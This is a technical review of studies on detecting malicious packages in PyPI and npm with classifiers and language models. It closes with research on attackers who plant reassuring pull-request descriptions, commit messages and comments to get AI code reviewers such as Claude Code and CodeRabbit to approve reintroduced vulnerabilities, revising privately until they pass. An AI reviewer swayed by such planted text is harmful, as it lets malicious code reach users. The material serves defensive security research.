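The term *pr* is the share of all releases that the detector flags correctly, and (1 − *p*)*f* is the share that it flags wrongly. In the live test:

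- *p* = 354 ÷ 122,396 = 0.289%
- *r* = 242 ÷ 354 = 68.4%
- *f* = 1,210 ÷ 122,042 = 0.991%

Out of 100,000 releases, about 289 would be malicious. The detector would catch 198 of them and also flag about 989 of the 99,711 harmless ones, so its precision would be 198 ÷ (198 + 989), or 16.7%.

Better recall would barely help, because a detector that caught every malicious release at the same false positive rate would still have a precision of only about 23%. At the original recall, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.2% for at least half the alerts to be correct. The original detector, with the same error rates, would have a precision of 98.6% on a test set that was half malicious, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor estimate of precision on a registry. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring this difference, the base-rate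 fallacy, among the common pitfalls of the field.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even more misleading here. The detector scored 98.92%, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 99.71%.

A detector can avoid the problem by raising very few alarms. *MalGuard* flagged 144 of 64,348 new PyPI packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious, a precision of 78%. If nearly all the packages it passed were harmless, its false positive rate was about 0.05%. But the reviewers checked only the flagged packages, so nobody knows how much malware it missed.

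### Too much adversarial training

Adversarial training did worse in the live test than on the benchmark. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten versions, adding between 10% and 100% of the disguised packages to the training data. The model without adversarial training caught 242 malicious releases. The version with 20% of the disguised packages caught 246, and the other nine each caught fewer than 242. The version with all of them caught only 146, and its recall fell to 41.24%.

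The order in which they added packages may help explain this. They began with the disguised packages that the original model still rated most suspicious, so the last ones added looked the most harmless. A model trained to label such packages malicious may be worse at separating ordinary malware from ordinary software.

The gain of four releases is weak evidence, since the researchers picked the 20% version because it did best on these same uploads. The improvement did at least come from disguised releases, as one would expect. Of the releases that showed signs of disguise, the 20% version caught 65 and the model without adversarial training caught 59. Of the others, they caught 181 and 183 respectively. Adversarial training couldn't add much here, because only 66 of the 254 malicious releases that at least one of the two models caught were disguised in any of the ways the researchers had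 studied.

A later set of uploads, from 31 March to 6 May 2025, is a fairer test because the researchers had already chosen 20%. It contained 216 known malicious releases.

| Training data | Caught without adversarial training | Caught with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | 147 | 153 |
| Benchmark and the 2024 uploads | 167 | 180 |

Adversarial training helped in both cases, but adding recent uploads helped more. Classifiers in the npm study performed worse as they aged, but that study did not retrain its tools. Here, newer data recovered a good part of the lost recall, though the best model still missed 36 of the 216.

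### A threshold for PyPI and a threshold for a company

The researchers used the best of those four models as the final detector and tested it in two settings over the same 37 days. To keep unnoticed malware out of the harmless training examples from 2024, they included only packages with a SourceRank of at least 8. This filter is questionable because Montaruli's other study found SourceRank unreliable on new uploads, and because it removes many obscure but harmless packages, which a registry's classifier most needs to recognise.

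On PyPI, the choice of threshold had these effects.

| Maximum false positive rate | Malware caught, of 216 | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

PyPI had tried automatic malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms, so the researchers chose the 0.1% setting. It gave about 2.5 correct alerts and 2.2 false alarms a day, and missed 57% of the known malware.

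They argue that this fits the time PyPI's maintainers have. Earlier interviews put that time at about 20 minutes a week, with about a minute for each alert. They calculate that the false alarms would take 15 minutes. But maintainers can't tell which alerts are false without checking, and checking all 173 would take about 33 minutes a week. According to *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), PyPI's administrators considered even a false positive rate of 0.01% unacceptably high, and this setting allows ten times that. The detector could still be useful to outside researchers who scan uploads and have more time to check them.

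The second setting was a multinational software company that used 584 Python packages in some of its products. Those packages had 1,596 releases during the study. With so few releases to check, the company could use the threshold that had produced a 10% false positive rate on PyPI. That threshold produced 46 false alarms, or 1.2 a day, compared with about 247 a day on PyPI.

The number of releases explains only part of the difference. The threshold also flagged just 2.9% of the company's releases, perhaps because established packages looked more like the harmless examples in the training data. A false positive rate measured on one collection of packages may not hold on another, even with the same detector and threshold.

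None of the company's packages came under attack during the study, so it could not measure recall. The researchers expected to catch about 90% of malware at this threshold, but that figure comes from malicious uploads to PyPI as a whole. The company's main threat is an attacker taking over a package it already uses. If the classifier has learned to treat signs of an established project as signs of safety, it could catch fewer of those attacks.

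### Why GuardDog scored both 90% and 7%

GuardDog caught 89.92% of the malware in the npm benchmark but only 6.63% in the Montaruli test. Other studies ran it on PyPI packages without forcing its false positive rate down to 1%. One of them, *CHASE* (2026), used 500 malicious packages and 2,500 recently published harmless ones. The false positive rates below are calculated from the false alarms in each study, except for the fixed 1%.

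| Test of GuardDog | Registry | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | npm | 89.92% | about 2.5% |
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, main test set | PyPI | 94.42% | about 6% |
| *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, newer packages | PyPI | 68.12% | 6–7% |
| *CHASE* | PyPI | 85.40% | 8.2% |
| Montaruli and colleagues | PyPI | 6.63% | fixed at 1% |

The limit on false alarms explains most of the gap. At default settings, GuardDog's false-alarm rate exceeded 1% in all of these tests, so it could meet the limit only by suppressing alerts. XGBoost can drop its least certain alerts first, but a tool that doesn't rank its alerts has to drop correct alerts along with false ones. Montaruli and colleagues used GuardDog 1.7.0, and Datadog says that even version 2.0 listed every rule match without any measure of confidence.

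In *CHASE*, GuardDog had a recall of 85.4% and a false positive rate of 8.2%. If it discarded alerts at random to bring the false positive rate down to 1%, it would have to discard about 88% of them, and its recall would fall to about 10%. The Montaruli team may have applied its limit differently, but the calculation shows that rules that match most malware could still end up with a recall of 6.63%. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, stricter thresholds also reduced the scanners' false alarms but left them catching too little malware to be useful.

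The registry matters less, because GuardDog's recall in the other PyPI tests was between 68% and 94%. Its advantages in the npm benchmark, including its rule for install scripts and its role in checking the labels, therefore can't account for a fall to 7%.

The new risk score in version 3.0 lets users set a threshold. The results in the table come from older versions, so they don't show how well the score separates malware from harmless packages at a 1% false positive rate.

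## Language models as readers of packages

Unlike a trained classifier, a language model works from the code itself, so it can compare what a package does with what the package is supposed to do. It also doesn't need to be trained on malware first. But the model's judgement is one step in a longer process, and evidence can be lost before or after that step.

### From archive to verdict

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes SocketAI, a system built by the security company Socket that follows the usual steps. A program sends each file of an npm package to a language model separately and asks for a report with several scores between 0 and 1, including one for malware.

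The model then checks its own work. In the GPT-4 version, it writes three reports on a file. It then receives a second prompt containing the file and the reports, with instructions to look for mistakes and justify any risk score above 0.5, and writes three revised reports. In response to a third prompt, it picks the best revised report and improves it. If any file's final malware score exceeds 0.5, the system flags the whole package for a person to check.

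This rule can catch a single bad file among many harmless ones, but it also lets false alarms add up. Suppose the model wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless files. If its errors were independent, it would flag a harmless package of *n* files with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With *f* at 0.5% and 20 files, that comes to 9.5%. Errors within one package are probably related, so the real figure would be lower.

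Some false alarms are not based on anything in the code. In the Zahan test, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 195 packages, and in 173 of them it described attacks that did not exist, mostly in files that were empty or nearly empty. It described one file, which contained only the words "place holder", as probably collecting system information. GPT-4 correctly classified that file as containing no code, and it wrongly flagged only three packages in total.

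Reading files separately also hides the connections between them. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which an npm manifest starts one script, which then loads another. A model that reads one file at a time may find nothing suspicious in any of them.

### Files the model never reads

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual limit at 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Legitimate JavaScript files can exceed this because developers often bundle a project and its dependencies into one file. Attackers can also benefit from large files. In June 2026, a campaign compromised ai-sdk-ollama, a package with more than 100,000 weekly downloads. The malicious code was in a 4.5 MB file, and scanners often skip files of that size.

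The CASHEWS researchers, who all work at Socket, tested three inexpensive models on 512 npm files of more than 25,000 tokens, 166 of them malicious. They used either one prompt or a three-stage process like SocketAI's. If a file was too large for a model to read, they counted it as passed. They then repeated the test with CASHEWS, their program for shortening files.

| Model | Process | Files read | Malware missed | Malware missed with CASHEWS |
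|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | One prompt | 69.5% | 36.7% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | Three stages | 69.1% | 30.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | One prompt | 69.7% | 34.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Three stages | 85.7% | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | One prompt | 69.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Three stages | 69.1% | 40.4% | 22.3% |

CASHEWS decodes disguised code, splits bundles into parts, removes code that doesn't affect sensitive operations such as network requests, and abbreviates long names and strings. If the result is still too large, it sends the model only the three parts with the most sensitive operations and data sources. This let the models analyse at least 98.8% of the files, but they still missed between 16% and 22% of the malware. They missed some of it because the malicious part ranked fourth and so wasn't sent.

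Shortening a file can also make it easier to understand. DeepSeek first called one disguised file "likely a legitimate commercial library". Once the file was decoded, DeepSeek reported that the code sent licence credentials and system information to an outside address.

The table also casts doubt on the value of self-review. The three-stage process seemed to help GPT-5.6 Luna at first, but Luna had also read more of the files that way. When nearly all the files were readable with either method, a single prompt missed slightly less malware. Only GPT-5 nano, an older model, still did better with three stages. On the original files, three stages cost three to eight times as much as a single prompt.

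Some systems skip files to save money. Zahan and colleagues sent GPT-4 only the files that CodeQL had flagged, which cut the number of files from 18,754 to 4,146 and the cost from $2,014 to $482. This works only if CodeQL misses few malicious packages. It flagged 97% of them in this test, but its rules came from a study of the same malware, so it might miss more in new uploads.

Some tests leave out file selection. *Many hands make light work* (Zeshan, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2026) describes LAMPS, a system that gives separate AI agents the jobs of fetching a package, extracting its files, classifying them and combining the verdicts. LAMPS was 97.7% accurate on 6,000 files, but all of them were setup.py, the script that installs a Python package, so that result doesn't measure how well it finds malicious code elsewhere in a package. On a second, multi-file dataset of 1,296 files, its accuracy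 was 99.5%.

### Naming what the malware does

Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, asked 13 models whether a package was malicious and, if so, what it did. They assembled 370 malicious and 3,700 harmless PyPI packages, but running every model on all of them with five prompting methods and up to three randomness settings would have cost too much. For the first question, they therefore used 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages and showed the models one file from each.

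The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, with GPT-4.1 the highest. With the best settings for each model, the mean was 0.91 and four models made no mistakes. These perfect scores are weak evidence, because a model with a true recall of 75% would catch all ten malicious packages about one time in 18, and because the researchers chose each model's best settings after seeing the results. Most errors were false alarms, and precision was below 50% in about half the combinations of model and settings.

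Adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered the mean F1 from 0.74 to 0.23. A program that flagged every package would have scored about 0.18, so most models had stopped telling malicious packages from benign ones, though GPT-4.1 still scored 1.0.

For the second question, the researchers used all 370 malicious packages and had the models choose from a list of 47 suspicious behaviours in seven categories. With the best settings, the mean F1 was 0.75 for the categories and 0.52 for the individual behaviours. Timeouts, formatting problems and other errors made 30% of all answers unusable. Of the usable answers, only 0.3% were completely correct, while 74% named some behaviours correctly, missed others and added some that weren't there. Even a perfect answer would not have located the malicious code, since the test scored the names of behaviours and not line numbers.

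Some of the errors came from missing information or wrong labels. A reviewer needs to know which packages are popular to recognise a name that imitates one, and the models had no list of them. In one package, the label referred to an attack that its author had disabled, while the model correctly named a command that would run. But the models also mistook ordinary code for attacks, for instance by treating the download of a safe program as the delivery of malware.

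Ryan and colleagues recommend using models to pick out packages for human review, but not to explain what those packages do. That seems right, because an analyst who checks only the behaviour named in a model's report could find it harmless, dismiss the alert and miss the real attack.

### SocketAI and IntelGuard

SocketAI has a model criticise its own reports. IntelGuard, the system in the *Bridging Expert Reasoning* paper, instead gives the model outside evidence. Its developers collected 8,024 web pages about known malicious packages and kept 4,420 that contained both code and an expert's analysis. They used these pages to build a library of malicious code with explanations of why it was malicious.

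When IntelGuard receives a new package, it finds each sensitive operation and extracts the code that leads up to it, including code from other files. A model describes the extract in words. The system then converts both the extract and its description into vectors and searches the library for similar cases:

similarity = 0.5 × code similarity + 0.5 × description similarity

The model reads the extract alongside the closest cases and their explanations, then labels the extract malicious or benign. One extract labeled malicious is enough to flag the package.

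Guo and colleagues ran both systems on their npm benchmark, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model in each.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SocketAI | 98.21% | 44.41% |
| IntelGuard | 98.24% | 93.82% |

SocketAI's low recall has three reported causes. The self-criticism stage led the model to drop correct detections, conservative scoring left real malware below the 0.5 threshold, and a limit of 20 files per package left some malicious files unread. IntelGuard's recall is attributed to the retrieved cases, which give the model something to compare the code with.

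These reasons are plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much each contributed. Self-criticism can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 went through the same three stages in the original SocketAI test and reached 99% precision and 95% recall. That test used a stronger model and included every file, although it left out large packages to save money. The IntelGuard paper also tested a re-implementation of SocketAI, which caught 87.10% of malicious PyPI packages but only 43.58% of malicious npm packages, evidently because something about npm malware made the task harder.

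One possible reason for SocketAI's misses is that its model scores suspicious manifests too low. In the Zahan test, GPT-4 tended to give such manifests a malware score between 0.25 and 0.5 and to find the actual problem in the source code. If GPT-4.1 mini did the same, SocketAI would miss the 21% of the benchmark's malicious packages whose whole attack is in the manifest. These packages would still account for less than half of its misses.

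The comparison also has a conflict of interest. Five of the benchmark's ten authors, including the lead author, helped build IntelGuard. They re-implemented SocketAI from its published description because its code isn't public, and they acknowledge that Socket's own version may perform better.

IntelGuard may also have benefited from overlap between its library and the benchmark. Its developers chose the library's packages from OSV, a public database of malicious packages, and the benchmark took some of its malware from the same database. IntelGuard could therefore have retrieved an expert's analysis of the very package it was judging. The benchmark study reports no check for this. The developers excluded such overlap from their own npm test, and IntelGuard's recall there was still 97.67%, so it probably doesn't need the overlap to do well.

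### Disguised code

Guo, Song and colleagues also used an off-the-shelf tool to disguise the code in 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless Python packages. IntelGuard's accuracy was 96.50% on the disguised code, compared with 99.00% on ordinary code. GPT-4o mini, without the library, was only 52.82% accurate and missed 85% of the malware.

The paper attributes this 44-point gap to the library, but IntelGuard used a different model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI, which has no library and ran on GPT-4.1 mini and a smaller related model, was right 84.13% of the time. The library therefore probably accounts for much less than the full gap.

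Disguising code mainly increased false alarms in both systems. Judging by the published precision and recall, IntelGuard's false positive rate rose from 0.5% to about 4%, and SocketAI's from 6.5% to about 19%. Some honest developers disguise their code to protect it from copying, so a registry would have to deal with these alarms.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports similar results for PyGuard, another system from IntelGuard's lead author. PyGuard retrieves patterns of behaviour that its developers extracted partly from older detectors' mistakes. Its accuracy was 99.50% on ordinary Python packages and 98.28% on disguised ones.

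Retrieved cases seem to have helped IntelGuard and PyGuard, whereas worked examples made most models worse in the Ryan study. This may be because IntelGuard and PyGuard retrieve cases that resemble the code under review.

### Reading only what changed

Attackers who take over an established package usually add a little malicious code to a lot of harmless code. A reviewer can read only what changed since the previous version. Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, built a tool that standardises the formatting and variable names in both versions, strips out the comments, and then removes repeated code. The remaining text was on average 95% shorter than the whole package. About 17% of whole packages exceeded the models' 128,000-token limit, compared with 1.5% of the condensed differences.

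The researchers asked each model whether an update was malicious and let it answer freely. A small classifier, trained on answers the researchers had labelled by hand, then turned each answer into a verdict. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash each caught all 209 malicious samples. Out of 2,000 ordinary updates, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 8, GPT-4 Turbo 16 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 75.

The 209 samples are much less varied than one would expect from that number. Only 46 were real malicious updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added, and all appear to come from one cryptocurrency-mining campaign. A model that recognised that campaign's code would have got most of the test right.

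The researchers also ran GPT-4o on live updates to popular npm packages for almost three months. They skipped updates that changed no code and the 2.6% that were too long, which left 7,661. The model flagged seven, and the researchers found no clear malware in them. So few flags would be a manageable workload, but the test can't measure recall. The researchers also got two known attacks past all three models by making mild changes to them, although GPT-4o was harder to fool than the others.

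### Malware the model may have seen in training

A model's training data may include a malicious package or articles about it. A test on that package then partly measures memory, and the result may not hold for new malware. Researchers call this data contamination.

Training-data contamination could have affected most of these results. Wyss and colleagues used well-documented attacks that predate their models' release. Their tool changes the code, which makes word-for-word recall less likely, but a model could still recognise a famous attack from the attack's behaviour. At least two-thirds of the malware in the npm benchmark dates from before 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini's training data runs to June 2024. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gap between SocketAI and IntelGuard, since both used GPT-4.1 mini, but it could have raised both scores.

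Ryan and colleagues accept that their models may have seen the test packages. They argue that the models' trouble naming the packages' behaviours proves that remembering a package isn't the same as understanding it. That is true, but it doesn't make the detection scores more trustworthy, because a model that only remembered that a package was malicious would also give good verdicts and poor explanations.

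The most direct check for memorization is to use malware that appeared after the model's training data ends. IntelGuard detected 98.75% of 959 malicious PyPI packages published after January 2025. *MalTotal* (2026) reports that its detector, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as the models, still performed well on 260 Python and JavaScript packages from the same period. These results make it unlikely that the systems depend on remembering particular packages. But attackers reuse code, so a package published in 2025 may contain code that the model saw in an older one.

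The CASHEWS test goes further by using packages from January 2025 to July 2026 and excluding duplicates from the same campaign. The models it tested may still have been trained on the older packages.

IntelGuard also scanned PyPI between July and October 2025 and identified 54 malicious packages that nobody had reported. PyPI confirmed 24 of them, and the other 30 had disappeared from the registry before the researchers reported them. IntelGuard's recall in that scan is unknown.

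### Time, cost and newer models

The published times and costs below come from different packages and years, so they are only a rough comparison. Some per-package figures are calculated from the studies' totals and prices.

| System | Model | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocketAI, original test | GPT-4 | Not given per package | About $0.39 per package |
| SocketAI, re-implemented for PyPI | GPT-4.1 mini and nano | 114 seconds | $0.135 per package |
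| IntelGuard, PyPI test | GPT-4.1 mini | 29 seconds | $0.018 per package |
| Wyss and colleagues | GPT-4o | 12 seconds (median) | About $0.13 per update |

At npm's volume of 30,000 packages a day, the re-implemented SocketAI would cost about $4,000 a day and IntelGuard about $540. IntelGuard was cheaper and faster when it scanned PyPI, at $0.0016 and 5.3 seconds per package, possibly because many real uploads are small.

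*CHASE* reports on a system that uses several AI agents to investigate a Python package. Its median time was 4.5 minutes, which would take up nearly all of npm's typical five-minute wait. It caught 98.4% of the malware and wrongly flagged only 0.08% of harmless packages. If those rates held on PyPI, where 0.289% of releases were malicious in the Montaruli test, about 78% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 16.7% for the XGBoost classifier. But the 0.08% is based on only two false alarms among 2,500 packages. The true rate could easily be three times as high, and then only about half of the alerts would be correct.

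Most of these studies used models from 2023 to 2025. The most recent, the CASHEWS test, included a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the researchers chose all three models for cheap scanning at scale. None of the studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. Those models may well understand disguised code better, but they will still miss malware in any file that the scanning program doesn't send them.

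## How claims attached to code shift a model's judgement

A model that receives every relevant file may also receive the pull request's title and description, comments in the code, and commit messages, which are short notes the author attaches to each saved change. This text is meant to explain what the author changed and why, but a dishonest author can use it to claim that a harmful change is safe.

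A claim attached to code may sway a model without instructing it, through the framing effect, in which the way a question is presented changes the answer even though the facts stay the same. Psychologists first described this effect in people. When a code author induces it in an AI reviewer, the result is evaluator capture.

### The same files under five prompts

Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, tested six models on 497 files from real projects, of which 247 contained a publicly disclosed vulnerability and 250 were fixed versions. Some of the flaws let an attacker inject scripts or database commands into a website, and others made a C program read or write outside its allotted memory. The vulnerable and fixed versions look much alike, because the median fix changed only five lines, while the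 median file had 707.

The researchers asked each model about each file five times, for a total of 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, two suggested that the file contained a vulnerability, and two suggested that it didn't. Each pair had a weak suggestion and a strong one that named the type of flaw. Every prompt asked for a verdict, a line number and an explanation.

Adding a claim to the prompt that the flaw was absent cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable model, fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%. Warning the models that a flaw was present had little effect on most of them, because they already flagged nearly every file.

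In this experiment, the reassurance was part of the reviewer's prompt, which an outside attacker normally can't edit. The experiment shows that models are susceptible to framing, but not that someone submitting a pull request can exploit this.

### Fewer alarms on every file

A lower detection rate could mean that the model has become worse at telling vulnerable files from fixed ones, or only that it now flags fewer files, whether or not they are vulnerable. Subtracting the percentage of fixed files flagged from the percentage of vulnerable files flagged can separate these two explanations. A model that flagged files at random would score about zero, and a perfect model would score 100 points.

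With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged at least 88% of the fixed files. Its alarm rate after the reassurance can't have been below zero. That limits the difference in each case:

- neutral prompt: 97.2 − (88 or more) = 9.2 points or less
- told the flaw was absent: 3.6 − (0 or more) = 3.6 points or less

GPT-4o-mini could barely tell the files apart to begin with, so losing that ability could explain at most 9.2 points of the 93.6-point fall in its detection rate. Most of the fall must have come from a higher threshold for flagging files.

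Newer models behave similarly. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and the fixed version of each. In one test, the prompt opened with either an alarming or a reassuring statement about the consequences of the review. The table shows the changes in percentage points when the reassuring statement replaced the alarming one.

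| Model | Detection rate | Alarm rate on fixed code | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | −21.5 | −21.7 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −19.9 | −20.6 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −13.6 | −18.7 | +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −36.3 | −30.6 | −5.7 |

The researchers also varied what the prompt said about the code author's reputation and about earlier security checks. Across all 48 combinations of model and context, a one-point change in the detection rate went with a 0.994-point change in the alarm rate. They compare framing to a volume knob because the two rates move together.

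Half of the functions were vulnerable, and precision stayed between about 49% and 55%, so these models did little better than guessing. Since they could barely tell vulnerable functions from safe ones, framing couldn't reduce that ability much. The result therefore doesn't show that a good reviewer would still be able to tell them apart under the same framing.

Compared with a neutral prompt, a reassuring statement about the code lowered detection by an average of 25 points, while an alarming one left it almost unchanged. Asking the models to look for violations of secure coding guidelines raised detection by 16 points, but the models also flagged code that had already been fixed.

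### Real bugs and wrong reasons

The subtraction counts every alarm on a fixed file as a mistake, but some of these alarms were correct. Mitropoulos and colleagues examined 240 of them, 40 from each model, and found that about a quarter pointed to a different, real bug that the project's developers later fixed. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The models may have seen some of those later fixes in training.

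An unrelated bug in the fixed version of a file is usually in the vulnerable version too, since the two differ by only a few lines. A model that reports this bug in both versions is right both times, but the two reports cancel out in the subtraction. The difference measures whether a model notices one particular fix, so it can badly understate how useful the model is.

The detection rate, on the other hand, overstates how often the models find the disclosed flaw, because it counts a flag as correct even when the explanation is wrong. With the neutral prompt, only 54.0% of Opus 4.5's flags on vulnerable files identified that flaw, and only 42.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. The rest named some other problem or were too vague to check.

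When the prompt said the flaw was absent, the share of Opus 4.5's flags with the right explanation rose to 61.5%. Multiplying by the detection rate gives the share of vulnerable files in which it found the actual flaw:

- neutral prompt: 95.7% × 54.0% = 51.7%
- told the flaw was absent: 88.8% × 61.5% = 54.6%

Opus 4.5 found the disclosed flaw about as often after the reassurance as before. Its detection rate fell because it raised fewer flags with the wrong explanation. This doesn't account for GPT-4o-mini's drop. It flagged so few vulnerable files after the reassurance that it can't have found the actual flaw in more than 3.6% of them.

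A model that flags more vulnerable functions doesn't necessarily identify their flaws correctly. In the Shahriar study, one change of context led GPT 5.2 to flag nine vulnerable functions that it had previously called safe. It identified the real flaw in two of them and part of it in two more, but was wrong about the flaw in the other five.

In two studies, models were easier to sway when the code itself contained fewer signs of a flaw. An earlier version of the Mitropoulos paper, which covered four of the six models, found that framing hid injection flaws more often than memory errors. In 34 cases, all four models missed the flaw after a reassuring prompt, typically because the code lacked a protection that someone could plausibly call unnecessary. Shahriar and colleagues found that context swayed models more on flaws that require reasoning about a program's state than on those with a recognisable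 pattern.

### Known flaws in real projects

Mitropoulos and colleagues tested whether a contributor could exploit the effect against two products that review pull requests, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and the commercial review service CodeRabbit. They chose 20 open-source projects that used one of the two and collected 33 vulnerabilities the projects had already fixed. In isolated copies of the projects, they undid each fix and submitted the result as a pull request. Claude Code reviewed 17 of these changes, following each project's review instructions, and CodeRabbit reviewed 16.

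The researchers first gave each pull request a description that listed only the files it changed. Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16, so both were fairly good at catching these flaws without persuasion. However, both could consult the project's history, which contained the original fix, and they wouldn't have that advantage with a new flaw.

Blunt claims of authority or correctness didn't help the attacker. In 264 tests covering every combination of three kinds of stock claim, only one rejection became an approval, and CodeRabbit then rejected that pull request in all five repeat reviews. Some claims backfired. Claude Code approved one change with a neutral description but rejected it when the description made a claim that the code contradicted. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

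*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) summarises a similar result from Thornton, who tested eight models on code with comments arguing that it was safe. The comments had no significant overall effect on detection, but they did cause 28 misses. An average effect near zero is not very reassuring, because an attacker who can try many comments needs only one that causes a miss.

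An adaptive attacker who rewrote only the text around the code eventually won approval for 32 of the 33 changes. CodeRabbit kept rejecting the remaining change because of a dangerous function call, whatever the surrounding text said. The researchers didn't test human reviewers, but they expect people would find the pull requests suspicious.

### Removing the text

As a remedy, they tested hiding the author's text from the reviewer. Claude Code and CodeRabbit reviewed the successful pull requests again, with some or all of the descriptions, commit messages and comments removed. The table shows how many changes the two tools still failed to reject, with the few unclear verdicts counted as approvals.

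| Text the reviewer received | Claude Code, of 17 | CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 1 | 3 |
| Attacker's final text | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message removed | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments removed | 1 | 4 |
| All three removed | 1 | 3 |

The reviewers, especially CodeRabbit, still approved many pull requests when only the description was removed. The two 4s in CodeRabbit's column count different sets of four pull requests, so a commit message alone misled it in one case and comments alone misled it in another.

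According to the paper, redaction restored detection in all relevant cases, yet four approvals remain in the last row. The reviewers had approved the same four changes with neutral text, so persuasion hadn't caused those approvals. Persuasion had changed the verdict on the other 28, and redaction reversed all 28.

Those four approvals have other explanations. Claude Code's approval involved a flaw that affects only a configuration the project advises against. A bug in CodeRabbit's review pipeline caused the other three, and the researchers reported it to the company. When they simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in every repeat review.

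This result is strong evidence that the text caused the approvals, but weaker evidence that redaction would work as a defence, because the attacker had written for a reviewer that could read the text. With all the text removed, the reviewer saw almost the same input as in the neutral test, so almost the same verdicts were to be expected. An attacker who knew about the redaction could put effort into the code instead. The test also used only harmful changes, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer would misjudge an honest change without its explanation.

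A gentler option is to leave the text in place and tell the model to ignore it. In the earlier version of their study, Mitropoulos and colleagues found that a single persuasive attempt succeeded in 35% of cases against GitHub Copilot, used as an interactive assistant. Explicit instructions to ignore the text restored detection in all of those cases.

Shahriar and colleagues had less success with such instructions. They built a simulated review tool and added misleading text to code that each model had correctly flagged without it. The table shows how many of those detections each model lost.

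| Model | No defence | Strong instruction to distrust the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 33.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8% | 24.6% |
| Five open models | 74.7–97.2% | 39.0–88.5% |

The instruction helped GPT and Gemini a great deal but appears to have made Claude worse. Some of the lost detections may not be due to persuasion, because the original detections came from a simpler prompt with no pull-request text, and a model's answer can change by chance between runs. Still, with an instruction, the text's influence depends on the model's judgement. Redaction removes that dependence, as do the less drastic options of filtering the text or analysing it separately.

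### Private retries and a single review

The attacker in the Mitropoulos study could test pull requests against the reviewer before submitting them, and a project's maintainers can't easily prevent this. Anyone can run Claude Code or subscribe to CodeRabbit, and open-source projects often publish their review settings. An attacker can therefore keep revising a pull request on a private copy of the project, for under $2 per attempt in this study, until the reviewer approves it. The maintainers' reviewer then sees only the final version.

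Part of this advantage could be luck, since the chance of at least one approval grows with the number of attempts. Claude Code had rejected 16 neutral pull requests. When each was resubmitted ten times, it approved 7 of the 160 submissions, or 4.4%. If the reviews were independent, about 36% of the changes would be approved at least once in ten attempts. But all seven approvals went to two of the 16 changes, or 12.5%. CodeRabbit's results were similar, with at least one approval for 2 of 13 changes.

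Writing new text for each attempt worked better than resubmitting the same pull request, but revising the text in response to the reviewer's objections worked best. The attacker's first persuasive text got 15 of the 33 changes approved, and revision got 17 of the other 18 approved. When the attacker instead wrote ten new texts for each of those 17 changes without seeing any objections, at least one text succeeded for only seven of them.

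A pull request that passes an attacker's private test may still be rejected when it is submitted publicly. When the researchers repeated the reviews of approved pull requests, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66% of the time. Maintainers could stop more of these pull requests by requiring approvals from two separate runs. If every pull request had the same 76% chance, Claude Code would approve it twice in a row 58% of the time. But some pull requests are approved more consistently than others, which makes two approvals in a row more likely. A second run would raise the share that Claude Code stops from 24% to at most 42%, and an attacker could also rehearse against two runs.

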